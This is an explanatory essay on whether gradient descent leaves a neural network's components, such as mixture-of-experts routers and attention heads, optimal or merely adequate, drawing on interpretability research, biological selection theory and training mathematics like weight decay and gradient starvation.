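# Does gradient-based training make a network's components optimal or merely adequate?

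## What would it mean for a trained component to be optimal, or only adequate?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose an architecture, which fixes how the weights combine with an input to produce an output, and start the weights at random values. They then run a program that changes the weights little by little to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the whole network's outputs are. It does not measure the performance of each part separately. Yet a finished network has parts with recognisable jobs, some that engineers built for a purpose and others that researchers found afterwards. Training on one overall loss might make each part as good as it could be, or it might leave many of them only good enough to be worth having.

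### The training loop

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a convenient example. A language model takes a text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) uses the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*, with its last word, "way", missing, to illustrate how a model learns to do this.

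The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through its layers until probabilities come out at the end. This is the forward pass. The loss depends on the probability p that the model gave to the right word, and the usual formula is −log p. At p = 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, at p = 0.1 it is 2.3, and it reaches zero only when the model is certain of the right answer. Next comes the backward pass, a calculation that runs from the loss back through the layers and yields the gradient, a list with one entry for every weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly and all the others stayed put. The program then shifts every weight a small distance downhill:

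new weight = old weight − (learning rate) × (slope of the loss for that weight)

After that it takes the next piece of text and starts again. The tutorial *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy* implements the whole loop in a few lines of code. The small steps are necessary because no formula gives the best weights of a neural network directly, as one does for simpler statistical models like linear regression. UBC Statistics' *Lecture 19* introduces gradient descent for this reason. A later phase, fine-tuning, adjusts the same weights towards answers that people or other models rate highly.

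A gradient entry describes the effect of changing one weight while the rest of the network stays fixed, but each training update moves all the weights at once. Whether a change to one part is an improvement therefore depends on what the other parts are doing at that moment.

### Components and circuits

A component is a separable part of a network. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives single units, weights, attention heads and whole layers as examples. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

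Some components have a designer. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, proposed a layer made of up to thousands of small sub-networks, the experts, plus a gating network that picks a few of them for each input. Engineers now usually call the gating network a router and the whole arrangement a mixture of experts. If E_i(x) is the output of expert i for input x, and G(x)_i is the weight that the router gives it, the layer computes

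y = Σ G(x)_i · E_i(x)

with G(x)_i equal to zero for all but a few experts, so that the others need not run. The attraction is a very large network at the running cost of a small one. In current models the router is tiny. As Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, describe it, it multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, which gives a score for each expert, and the highest scorers run. In the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B that means 8 experts out of 128 at every layer.

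Other components have functions that nobody designed. An attention head lets the vector for one token take in information from earlier tokens, but the architecture leaves open which information. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, which copy earlier text. If "Ada Lovelace" occurs early in a document and "Ada" comes up again later, an induction head raises the probability that "Lovelace" follows. This takes a circuit of two heads in different layers. The earlier head writes information about the preceding token into each position, so the position of "Lovelace" records that "Ada" came before it. The later head, working at the second "Ada", finds that position and copies its token. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by this behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help. *On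 the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) stresses that the mechanism arises in standard training, without any change to the architecture.

Researchers can start with a component and look for its role, or start with a role and look for components that fill it, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Neither approach guarantees a neat match. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) warns that the obvious structural parts, including attention heads, often don't correspond to meaningful roles. Asking whether a head does its job well assumes that it has a job.

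### Three senses of "function"

The word "job" is also ambiguous. It can mean the component's intended function, which is what a designer built it to do. It can mean its selected function, which is the effect on the loss that explains why training built up and kept the component. Or it can mean the component's contribution on a given input, which can be large, nil or harmful.

The idea of a selected function comes from philosophy, where some theories tie a thing's function to the history that preserved it, with natural selection as the standard case. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) sets out one such theory, Ruth Millikan's account of language, in which a device can have a function even on occasions when it fails to perform it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training counts as selection in the full philosophical sense, while *The Vector Grounding Problem*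 (2023) describes this as less clear. Judging components requires only the weaker claim that each has a history of updates that strengthened some of its effects because those effects lowered the loss.

Researchers measure a component's contribution by ablation, which means removing the component or replacing its output and observing how the network behaves. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads and found that small models without their induction heads lost much of their ability to predict better as a text goes on. An ablation compares the component only with its absence, so it can show that the component helps but not that no alternative would work better.

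The router shows how far the three senses can diverge. Its designers meant it to pick a suitable combination of experts for each input, but its training signal has two sources, and neither quite matches that goal.

The prediction loss is one of them. Yoon and colleagues work out how the loss C on a single token changes with the score s_j of expert j:

∂C/∂s_j = g_j · ∇C · (E_j(x) − h) if expert j ran, and 0 if it did not

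Here h is the combined output of the experts that ran, g_j is expert j's share of that output, and ∇C is the gradient of the loss with respect to h. If shifting the mixture towards expert j would lower the loss, the update raises that expert's score. An expert that was not chosen computes nothing for this token, so its score gets no correction from the token, even if that expert would have predicted the next word perfectly.

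The other source is a load-balancing term, which engineers add to spread tokens over the experts. Its gradient depends on the router's probabilities and each expert's traffic, and carries no information about which experts would have predicted a particular token better. The selected function of a router is thus closer to blending the chosen experts well and keeping traffic even than to finding the best experts for each token.

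This difference seems to affect what the experts become. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found that the experts in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each specialise in an assortment of unrelated subjects rather than in a single one such as medicine. For each expert, they took the 20 features of the model's internal state that best predicted when it was selected, and sorted written descriptions of those features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 clusters on average, compared with one if each expert had a single subject and about 16.6 if features were assigned at random. Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations. Unrelated subjects rarely occur together, so they interfere less inside one expert, and balancing over small batches forces tokens on the same subject into different experts. The batch explanation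 looks weaker for OLMoE, another model they examined, whose batches held four million tokens.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, also trace routing to how similar the tokens' internal vectors are, rather than to subject matter. They found that the router of gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, suppresses the direction that all the vectors share, while the router of Trinity-Mini, which was trained without one, does not. The two models were also trained with different optimisers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the balancing loss. These results count against the assumption that training selected for the division of labour people had in mind, but an expert that handles a mix of tokens may still lower the loss more than a specialist would.

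The effect of the router's choice of experts varies greatly between tokens. Yoon and colleagues took correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written for difficult mathematics problems, and froze the model. At each token, they compared the router's choice of experts in the last layer with 32 alternatives that used the same amount of compute, scoring each by the probability it gave to the actual next token. On 78.7% of tokens, almost any choice worked, and the router's gave an average probability of 99.6%, compared with 99.8% for the best of the set. On the 6.9% they call fragile, where the alternatives gave the correct token an average probability of 50% or less, the router's choice gave 40.2% and the best gave 60.6%. The router's choice was the best of the 33 on only 0.8% of fragile tokens.

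That last figure sounds worse than it is. Chance would give 3%, and the alternatives came from adding random noise to the router's scores, so the router's actual choice is probably near the middle of the set and rarely the best or worst. It ranked in the top ten 36.7% of the time, against 30% by chance. The router is therefore close to uninformative on these tokens, rather than systematically bad. The comparison also relies on hindsight, because it picks the best choice after the next token is known. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement.

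### Standards of optimality

"Optimal" needs a comparison, and at least four are in use.

By the most demanding standard, a component is optimal only if it does its own job as well as possible. The router would have to pick the lowest-loss set of experts for every token. It falls short on fragile tokens, where its choice is worse than the best of just 33 sets, out of about 1.4 trillion ways to pick 8 experts from 128.

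A component is optimal given the rest of the network if changing it alone cannot lower the loss. If L(c, r) is the loss, where c is the component's weights and r is all the other weights, then c is optimal given r when L(c, r) ≤ L(c′, r) for every alternative c′. Yoon and colleagues ran something close to a direct test of this. They retrained only the final router, less than 0.001% of the weights, on about 2,000 correct solutions. Both Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b then did slightly better on problems from two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, for most of the attempt limits tested. They present this as a minimal existence check, which seems right. It suggests that the routers were not optimal given the rest, at least for hard mathematics. But the original training loss averages over every kind of text and may include a balancing term, so a router could minimize that loss and still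 be less than optimal for competition problems.

Components are jointly optimal when no other setting of all of them together gives a lower loss. Each component is then also optimal given the rest, because if changing one alone lowered the loss, the result would be a better joint setting. But components can each be optimal given the rest without being jointly optimal. For example, suppose one component writes a signal that another reads, and there are two possible formats. If both use format A the loss is 2, if both use format B it is 1, and if they disagree it is 5. When both use A, each is optimal given the other, because switching either one alone would raise the loss from 2 to 5. They are not jointly optimal, since switching both to B would lower the loss to 1.

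Shazeer and colleagues encountered a real case of this kind. Their gating network tended to keep choosing the same few experts. Those experts got more training and improved, so they were chosen even more often, while the others stayed poor. Given how poor the other experts were, avoiding them was the correct policy, and an expert that receives no tokens cannot improve. Each component was well suited to the rest, yet most of the network was wasted. To counter this, the researchers added a penalty that grows as the experts' shares of the work become more unequal. This changed the training objective, and a component that is optimal for the sum of prediction loss and penalty need not be optimal for prediction.

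Finally, a component can be the best possible under given limits of size, data and training time. The router's size limits it severely. Wang and colleagues point out that because the router is a single matrix P, it must give similar vectors similar scores. The simplest form of this bound is ‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖ for token vectors h₁ and h₂. When two tokens have nearly the same vector, a matrix with an ordinary norm cannot score the experts very differently for them, even if that would be useful. So the best possible matrix may still be a mediocre router. Training cost is another limit. Yoon and colleagues would like future training to score some of the routes not taken, but they leave open whether this could be done at full scale without losing the savings that make a mixture of experts worthwhile. If it can't, today's routers might be near the best possible for their training budget.

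A component is adequate when it helps enough for training to keep it but performs its function less well than an available alternative. That judgment means little unless we specify the alternative, so the same component can pass one test and fail another. Yoon and colleagues specified a different selection of the same experts that uses the same amount of compute.

### Two expectations

On one view, training should produce excellent components. Every weight receives its own correction at every step, so as long as some change to a component would lower the loss, the weights move in that direction. A modern network has billions of weights, so such a change almost always exists, and training runs are long. A poor component would then be either unfinished or limited by size or data. How much of this can be proved about gradient descent is a separate question.

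The opposing view is that training only requires each component to help enough, so a component can remain mediocre indefinitely. The loss measures the performance of the whole network. A component that helps a little gets reinforced, and once other components compensate for its weaknesses, improving it would lower the loss very little. Alternatives that never run, such as the experts a router passes over, are never evaluated.

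If training makes every component optimal, changing one component while the rest stay frozen should improve the network very little, and a hand-built solution should not outperform the trained one. If training makes components only adequate, room for such improvements should be common, and further training on the same loss should reduce it only slowly. The small improvement from retraining a single router favours the second view, though only for one kind of component on one kind of problem.

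## Does being kept by a selection process imply working well?

The view that training leaves components merely adequate has a precedent in biology. Like training, natural selection produces complicated parts without a designer, and it acts on the performance of the whole organism rather than on each part separately. Biologists and philosophers have argued for decades about how good this makes the parts. Few now think that selection guarantees excellence, and several of the reasons for doubting it apply to neural networks too. But gradient descent improves things in a different way from natural selection, so the idea that a part only has to pass some threshold of usefulness does not apply to networks without changes.

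### Function as history

Philosophers who hold the selected-effects theory define a trait's function by its past. Karen Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defends the version in which a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, illustrates the idea with zebras. If stripes spread because they warded off biting flies, warding off flies is their function. Stripes also entertain safari guests, but that effect is an accident because it played no part in their spread.

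On this theory, a trait's history determines whether it has a function, even if its present condition prevents it from performing that function. A broken arm still has its functions, though it cannot perform them. Most bees never sting anything, yet the sting still has a function. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) argues that definitions that ignore history cannot deal adequately with things that are unable to perform their functions.

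Being selected for doing something therefore implies very little about how well a trait does it. Selection favors a trait only over the alternatives that occur in the population. Suppose that zebras' striped coats deter 30% of flies, plain coats deter 10%, and the two are otherwise equal. Stripes will tend to spread, and deterring flies will become their function. This can happen even if a coat that deters 90% is biologically possible, as long as no zebra has ever had one.

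Christie et al. (2021) argue that the theory relies on too simple a picture of natural selection, and that a trait's selected effect often fails to explain why the trait exists. Similarly, finding that a component of a neural network has a useful effect doesn't establish that training produced the component because of that effect.

### Selection within a single brain

The traditional theory gives functions only to things that reproduce or get copied. That would exclude the parts of a neural network, such as attention heads, because they do not reproduce. Garson defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its "differential reproduction" or "differential retention" within a population, so a part that does not reproduce can still have a function if its activity helped it outlast others in the population.

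Trial-and-error learning is one example. An animal tries running, jumping and pulling a lever, and only pulling the lever produces food. The disposition to pull the lever then persists and displaces the others, and its function becomes producing food.

Garson's main example is competition between synapses, the connections between neurons. In the 1960s, experimenters covered one eye of newborn kittens. Most neurons in one layer of the visual cortex normally respond to both eyes, but after a few months, most neurons in that layer responded only to the open eye. Removing the patch did not reverse the change. The synapses serving the open eye must have driven out the others. Disuse alone can't explain the change, because kittens blinded in both eyes kept the usual proportion of neurons connected to both. In Garson's view, a surviving synapse gains the function of doing whatever made it survive.

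Garson requires selection to take place within a population, so that the theory does not attribute functions to too many things. Members of a population affect one another's chances of lasting, by competing or cooperating. Hard rocks on a beach last longer than soft ones, but resisting the waves is not the function of their hardness. One rock's survival normally makes no difference to another's, so the rocks are not a population in this sense. Garson also excludes Hebb's rule, by which the connection between two neurons strengthens when one frequently activates the other. He argues that the rule involves no selection, so on its own it can at most amplify functions that already exist.

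Gradient descent is hard to classify in these terms. An ordinary update looks more like Hebb's rule than like the kittens' synapses, since each weight moves according to its own slope and no competing weight is eliminated. But components do affect one another, because once one has corrected an error, changing the others to correct it lowers the loss less. The experts in a mixture of experts are the clearest candidates for functions in Garson's sense, because a fixed number of them run on each token, so routing a token to one expert means not routing it to another. Whether or not a component has a function in this sense, we can ask which of its effects lowered the loss and how well it produces them.

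### The dispute over adaptationism

Biologists who agree about a trait's function can still disagree about how well natural selection has fitted the trait to it. In *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the "adaptationist programme", which they saw as resting on faith in natural selection as an optimizing agent. By their account, an adaptationist divides an organism into separate traits and proposes an adaptive story for each. If a trait looks imperfect, the adaptationist attributes this to a trade-off with some other demand. Poor design is then treated as further evidence of adaptation, so it is hard to see what could count against the programme.

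The spandrels of the title are the tapering triangular spaces that form where a dome rests on rounded arches. They are a by-product of the arches. In St Mark's in Venice, artists later filled them with mosaics, which fit so neatly that the building might seem to have been designed around the mosaics. A biological trait can likewise be a by-product of something else, even if it looks useful today.

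Biologists who build optimality models replied that they don't assume perfection. A model of clutch size, for instance, calculates how many eggs would give a bird the most surviving young, given how much food the parents can bring. If real birds lay fewer, the modeller has probably missed a constraint. Modellers can use these models to test ideas about constraints without believing that natural selection always finds the best solution. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008) similarly argues that such models have a continuing role whatever happens to adaptationism.

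This reply seems right as a defence of a method, but it gives up the claim that matters here, because a method for discovering constraints does not show that traits are optimal. Gould and Lewontin's worry also remains, since a modeller who keeps adding constraints can eventually make almost any trait look optimal. Researchers have a better chance of settling such disputes in neural networks. If someone claims that a router is mediocre only because it is small, they can train a larger one and check whether it performs better.

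### The drift barrier

Research on mutation rates offers a more quantitative reason for imperfection. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so in 1937 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why natural selection had not reduced the mutation rate to zero. He speculated that preventing every mutation might be impossible. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* describes another answer, the biologist Michael Lynch's drift-barrier hypothesis.

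Gene variants become more or less common partly by luck, because chance affects which individuals leave offspring. This is called genetic drift, and it is stronger in small populations. As a rule of thumb, selection can reliably favour a variant only if its fitness advantage s exceeds roughly 1/N_e, where N_e is the effective population size, a measure of how strongly drift acts. With an N_e of 10,000, an advantage much smaller than 0.01% has almost no effect on whether a variant spreads.

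A simplified calculation shows how this halts improvement. Let u be the rate of copying errors, and suppose that these errors reduce fitness by c × u. A mutation that halves the error rate then has an advantage of

s = c·u / 2

Each halving is worth half as much as the one before. Improvement stalls when the next halving is worth about 1/N_e, which happens at

u ≈ 2 / (c·N_e)

On this calculation, a population ten times larger should reach an error rate about ten times lower. Improvement stops because the remaining gains are too small for selection to outweigh chance, not because of a physical limit.

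Mutation rates broadly fit this pattern. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* reports that they fall roughly in inverse proportion to effective population size (N_e), which varies about a thousandfold across the tree of life. *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life* (Sung, Ackerman and colleagues, 2016) found evidence of the same relationship in 14 species of bacteria and eukaryotes, for mutations that insert or delete stretches of DNA. Enzymes may show a related effect. Those in secondary metabolism are on average about 30 times less efficient than those in central metabolism, which suggests that selection refines a part less when the organism depends on it less directly.

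The hypothesis does less well at finer scales. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* notes that it may not explain differences among mammals, or even among vertebrates, whose effective population sizes vary much less. Mutation rates above zero also have a rival explanation. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* lists two forces that can oppose a lower rate, namely that some mutations are beneficial and that accurate copying takes energy and time. If those forces are strong, a mutation rate that looks poorly refined could be a good compromise. An imperfect part is therefore not enough to show that selection stopped early.

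Cells have several layers of protection against copying errors, including a system called mismatch repair. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* reports that, in experiments, some populations without working mismatch repair quickly evolved lower mutation rates, although they could not recover mismatch repair itself. Other parts of the cell evidently had room to improve. The proposed explanation is that selection acts on the total error rate, so when one layer works well, selection on the others is weaker.

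### Leftovers in trained networks

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, applies evolutionary thinking to neural networks in her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient. She criticises researchers for explaining the structures in a finished model without looking at how they arose. Some of those structures may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because they were useful only earlier in training. Others may be side effects that were never useful, which she compares to junk DNA.

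She has reason to expect vestiges because language models behave much like n-gram models early in training, predicting the next word from the few words immediately before it, and learn more sophisticated linguistic patterns later. Mechanisms from the early phase could remain in the finished model, where a researcher might mistake them for essential ones.

In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra describes neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly only to one class of image, such as cats. Networks performed better when researchers prevented such neurons from developing, even though they look like exactly what the network needs. This is good evidence that the neurons were not the best available solution, but weaker evidence that they were vestigial, since they might never have been useful. Saphra suggests that they were vestigial only as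 a possibility.

Saphra points out that ablation, which might seem a simpler way to find leftovers, can mislead. Removing a useless part should change nothing, but a neuron may interact so strongly with the rest of the network that switching it off disrupts a task for reasons unrelated to the neuron's supposed job. Switching it off can also put the network into a state that it never encountered in training, where its behaviour may be erratic. Even without these problems, ablation cannot distinguish a part that lost its use from one that never had any.

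To study how a structure originated, she recommends repeating an analysis on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should appear at about the same time. Her example is a masked language model, which learns to fill in missing words. The model developed a type of internal structure, and its performance on difficult grammar improved rapidly straight afterwards.

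Checkpoints also helped her rule out a mistake in her own work. She and her co-authors had trained text classifiers from different random seeds and found that the finished models fell into distinct clusters, which generalised differently. They suspected that each cluster occupied its own basin, a low region of the loss surface that is hard to leave during training. But one cluster might just have contained slower runs that would eventually join the other. The checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

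Saphra accepts that causal claims require interventions, not just observations of training. Checkpoints can show when a structure appeared and what changed alongside it, but finding out whether the structure matters now still takes an experiment.

### Natural selection and gradient descent

Saphra also concedes in The Gradient that gradient descent is not literally biological evolution. One difference matters especially for the quality of components. A helpful mutation has to occur by chance, and because natural selection works on whole variants, the mutation's fate then depends partly on the rest of the organism that carries it. Gradient descent doesn't depend on a lucky change, because the backward pass calculates a useful direction for every weight at once.

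In a network with N weights, a small random change that reduces the loss typically reduces it about 1/√N times as much as a gradient step of the same length. For a billion weights, that is roughly 1/30,000 as much.

Gradient descent also has a definite quantity to reduce, the loss, which engineers choose and can measure. By contrast, some critics of adaptationism deny that natural selection is an optimization process, since average fitness need not rise.

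These differences undermine the simplest version of the argument for adequacy, that a part stops improving once it is useful enough to keep. Gradient descent keeps adjusting a component's weights as long as the loss has a slope with respect to them, however useful the component already is, although progress is slow when the slope is shallow.

Gradient-based training, like natural selection, has a noise floor. Training usually estimates the slope from a batch of examples rather than from all the data, and when the true slope is much smaller than the random error in that estimate, a single step is mostly noise. With B independent examples, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, so batch size has an effect loosely similar to that of population size in biology. The floor is easier to lower in training, though, because errors partly cancel over many steps and engineers can use larger batches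 or a smaller learning rate.

The result of gradient descent also depends on history. The gradient describes the loss only near the current weights, so it gives no information about a better arrangement far away. If two components use the worse of two signal formats, and every small change raises the loss, gradient descent will leave them that way. The clusters of text classifiers suggest that something similar can happen to whole networks, even if some of them escape.

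Side effects are at least as likely in neural networks as in biology. When several computations share a weight, gradient descent adjusts it according to their combined effect on the loss, so a change that helps one computation may alter another. Leftover parts may last longer in networks than in organisms. Random mutations gradually degrade an organ that selection no longer maintains, but when part of a network stops affecting the loss, the gradient for its weights is zero and leaves them unchanged.

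Compensation works in almost the same way in networks as in cells, because a network's loss, like a cell's total error rate, depends on all the parts together. Once one component has corrected most of an error, the gradient for improving another component that addresses the same error becomes smaller. The second component can then stay mediocre for a long time, even though its usefulness never reached any cut-off.

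Training can still impose thresholds through mechanisms other than the slope of the prediction loss. Weight decay steadily pulls all weights towards zero, so a component must help enough to withstand that pull. The router in a mixture of experts creates another threshold by passing over some experts. The experts passed over in Shazeer and colleagues' work were much like variants that selection discards.

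## What does gradient descent guarantee about each component?

Gradient descent settles only where the slope of the loss is zero for every weight. At such a point, a tiny change to any one component makes almost no difference to the loss. The method alone guarantees nothing more. The component may not be optimal even given the rest of the network, because a large change to it might still reduce the loss. Stronger guarantees exist, but they depend on assumptions about the network, the data or the task, and most concern the loss of the whole network rather than the quality of its parts.

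### A component's training signal

Suppose a component with weights θ produces an output h, and the rest of the network turns h into a final output z. By the chain rule of calculus, the slope of the loss L for the component's weights is a product of three factors:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂z · ∂z/∂h · ∂h/∂θ

The factor ∂L/∂z is the error at the output. In a language model, z holds a score for every possible next token, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The error for each score is p − y, where p is the token's probability and y is 1 for the right token and 0 for all others. The factor ∂z/∂h is the network's sensitivity to the component, meaning how much the final output changes when the component's output changes. The remaining factor, ∂h/∂θ, describes how the component's output depends on its own weights.

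The gradient doesn't measure how well a component performs its intended function. Training corrects a component's mistake only to the extent that the mistake raises the loss by changing the network's final output.

Because the signal is a product, it vanishes whenever one factor is zero. That is harmless if the factor is the output error and the network is already right for good reasons. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) analyzes a classifier that moves on to a new task. Training pushes against the features of the old classes in proportion to the probability the model still gives those classes, so the push becomes negligible once the model is confident about the new ones. Rounding can make a small signal exactly zero. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) show in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* that standard software does this to the gradient for the right answer's score when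 that score is much larger than all the others.

The signal also vanishes when later layers do not respond to the component, however bad the component is. The textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) explains that in a deep network, the sensitivity ∂z/∂h is a product with one factor for each later layer. If each of 20 later layers halves the signal, about a millionth of it reaches the component. Skip connections reduce this problem by carrying a layer's input past the layer unchanged.

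Finally, the component may be inactive. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. If a unit's input is negative on every training example, its slope is always zero, so its own weights get no correction. An expert that the router never picks gets no correction either. Theory also covers less extreme cases. *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (2026) distinguishes "lucky" neurons, whose gradients towards the relevant features have a guaranteed minimum size, from "unlucky" ones, which receive only small gradients towards any feature.

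All of this concerns a single example. Training averages the gradient over many examples, and large gradients can cancel, so a component that serves conflicting tasks may end up as a compromise that suits none of them.

### Two weights in series

A network with only two weights is enough to show what this means for the quality of components. Its input is always 1. One weight multiplies the input by a, the other multiplies the result by b, and the output ab should equal a target c. With weight decay in the form of a penalty on large weights, the loss is

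L = ½(ab − c)² + (λ/2)(a² + b²)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slopes are

∂L/∂a = (ab − c)·b + λa
∂L/∂b = (ab − c)·a + λb

Apart from the penalty, the signal for a is the output error, ab − c, times the network's sensitivity to a, which is b.

At a = b = 0, the loss has zero slope in both weights. While b is zero, changing a cannot affect the output and only adds to the penalty, so a = 0 is the best choice. The same holds for b while a is zero. Each weight is therefore optimal given the other, but the pair need not be optimal. With c = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the loss at zero is 0.125, and raising both weights to about 0.63 lowers it to 0.045.

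Gradient descent rarely gets stuck at this point, because it is a saddle. The slope there is zero, but the loss falls if both weights move a little in the same direction. Random starting values almost always include some offset in that direction, and training amplifies it.

To find the minimum, let s = ab be the strength of the whole two-weight part. For any given s, the penalty is smallest when the weights are equal in size, and it then comes to λ|s|. The problem reduces to minimizing

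½(s − c)² + λ|s|

For positive s the slope is s − c + λ, which is zero at s = c − λ. If c is smaller than λ, the slope is already positive at s = 0, so any increase in strength raises the loss. For positive c the minimum is therefore at

ab = max(c − λ, 0)

With λ = 0.1, this gives the following results.

| Ideal strength c | Strength at the minimum | Share of ideal strength | Share of squared error removed |
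|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.12 | 0.02 | 17% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 80% | 96% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% | 99% |

The part with c = 0.08 disappears even though it would make the output more accurate. At full strength, it would reduce prediction loss by 0.0032 but add 0.008 of penalty. The part with c = 0.5 survives at 80% of its ideal strength. Both results are optimal for the loss that training minimizes, which includes the penalty, but suboptimal for prediction alone.

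The threshold arises because the weights are in series. If a single weight w had to match c under the same penalty, the minimum would be w = c/(1 + λ), which is 91% of the ideal for every c, so nothing would disappear. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove a general version for pairs of matrices multiplied together in a network. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) traces the mathematics behind it to the inequality a² + b² ≥ 2|ab|, which also reduces the penalty to λ|s| in the two-weight case. In one of Kobayashi and colleagues' experiments, two five-by-five matrices had to reproduce five patterns with strengths from 0.2 to 1. As λ rose, each strength fell linearly to zero.

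Each attention head contains two such pairs of matrices. One determines which tokens the head draws on, and the other determines what information it passes along. Kobayashi and colleagues found that weight decay considerably reduced the number of independent patterns these pairs carried. This could damage a language model's performance, and they saw advantages in setting the decay for attention layers separately. So a head can lack a useful ability because that ability would reduce the loss by less than its weights would add to the weight decay penalty.

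### Weight decay in practice

Most large models do not minimize a penalised loss of exactly this kind. With plain gradient descent, adding the penalty to the loss is the same as shrinking every weight slightly at each step, as *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) shows. The two come apart in Adam, a popular training algorithm that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides its pull too, so weights with large gradients get less decay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a version called AdamW that applies the decay separately:

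new weight = old weight − η·m/(√v + ε) − η·λ·(old weight)

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), AdamW is now the default in many frameworks. GPT-3 and LLaMA both used λ = 0.1.

The threshold at c = λ does not apply to AdamW. *Cautious Weight Decay* suggests that AdamW in effect minimizes the plain loss while keeping each weight between −1/λ and 1/λ, although nobody has proved that it converges to such a solution. With λ = 0.1, those limits are −10 and 10. The part with c = 0.08 needs weights of only about 0.28, so on this account it would keep its full strength. This is because Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a weak but consistent gradient still produces a step of normal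 size.

But real gradients are noisy. When v mostly reflects noise, a weak gradient stays weak after the division, and the decay can again have a noticeable effect. Kobayashi and colleagues observed the loss of patterns with decoupled decay too, and found signs of it in the published weights of LLaMA 2. The exact threshold applies only to the penalised loss, but the tendency to lose weak parts seems more general.

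Weight decay also limits how long leftover components can last. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, AdamW takes about 23,000 steps to halve a weight that gets no gradient.

### Gradient starvation

Even with no penalty on its weights, a component can stop improving if others learn faster. In classification, including next-token prediction, the output error for the right answer has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that answer. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, this error falls from 0.5 to 0.01, and every component that could have contributed to the right answer gets a training signal one-fiftieth as strong.

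Suppose a simple classifier can use two features, both of which always indicate the right class, but the first is ten times as large as the second. During training, the weight on the first feature grows ten times as fast. Since a feature's contribution to the score is its weight times its size, the first contributes a hundred times as much. When the classifier gives the right class a probability of 0.99, the total score is about 4.6, and the second feature contributes only 0.05 of it. If the first feature is missing from a new example, the probability of the right class drops to 0.51, barely above chance. A classifier trained on the second feature alone would also have reached 0.99, after about a hundred times as many steps.

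The signal never reaches zero in this calculation, so in principle the second feature keeps improving. But getting from 0.99 to 0.9999 takes about a hundred times as many steps as reaching 0.99 did.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a related case, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues proved that in a network with two features that affect each other's learning, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes two classes and a very wide network that behaves almost linearly in its weights.

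They also demonstrated the effect in an ordinary small network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two curved clusters of points in a plane. When a straight line could not separate the clusters, the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them. The network then relied on horizontal position alone, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay and switching to Adam did not fix this, but a penalty on large output scores did. The penalty stops the scores from growing so large that the error disappears.

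Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation can prevent overfitting if new data share the dominant feature, because the network ignores the weaker ones. Starvation is also much less severe when the dominant feature sometimes gives wrong answers, because those examples keep producing large errors. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that, at high learning rates, updates from such examples can undo a network's growing reliance on a misleading feature. Neurons that mainly tracked the true class mostly kept doing so until the end of training, while those that tracked the misleading feature did not. The features most at risk of starvation are therefore those that would help only on examples the network already gets right.

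### Noise and unfinished training

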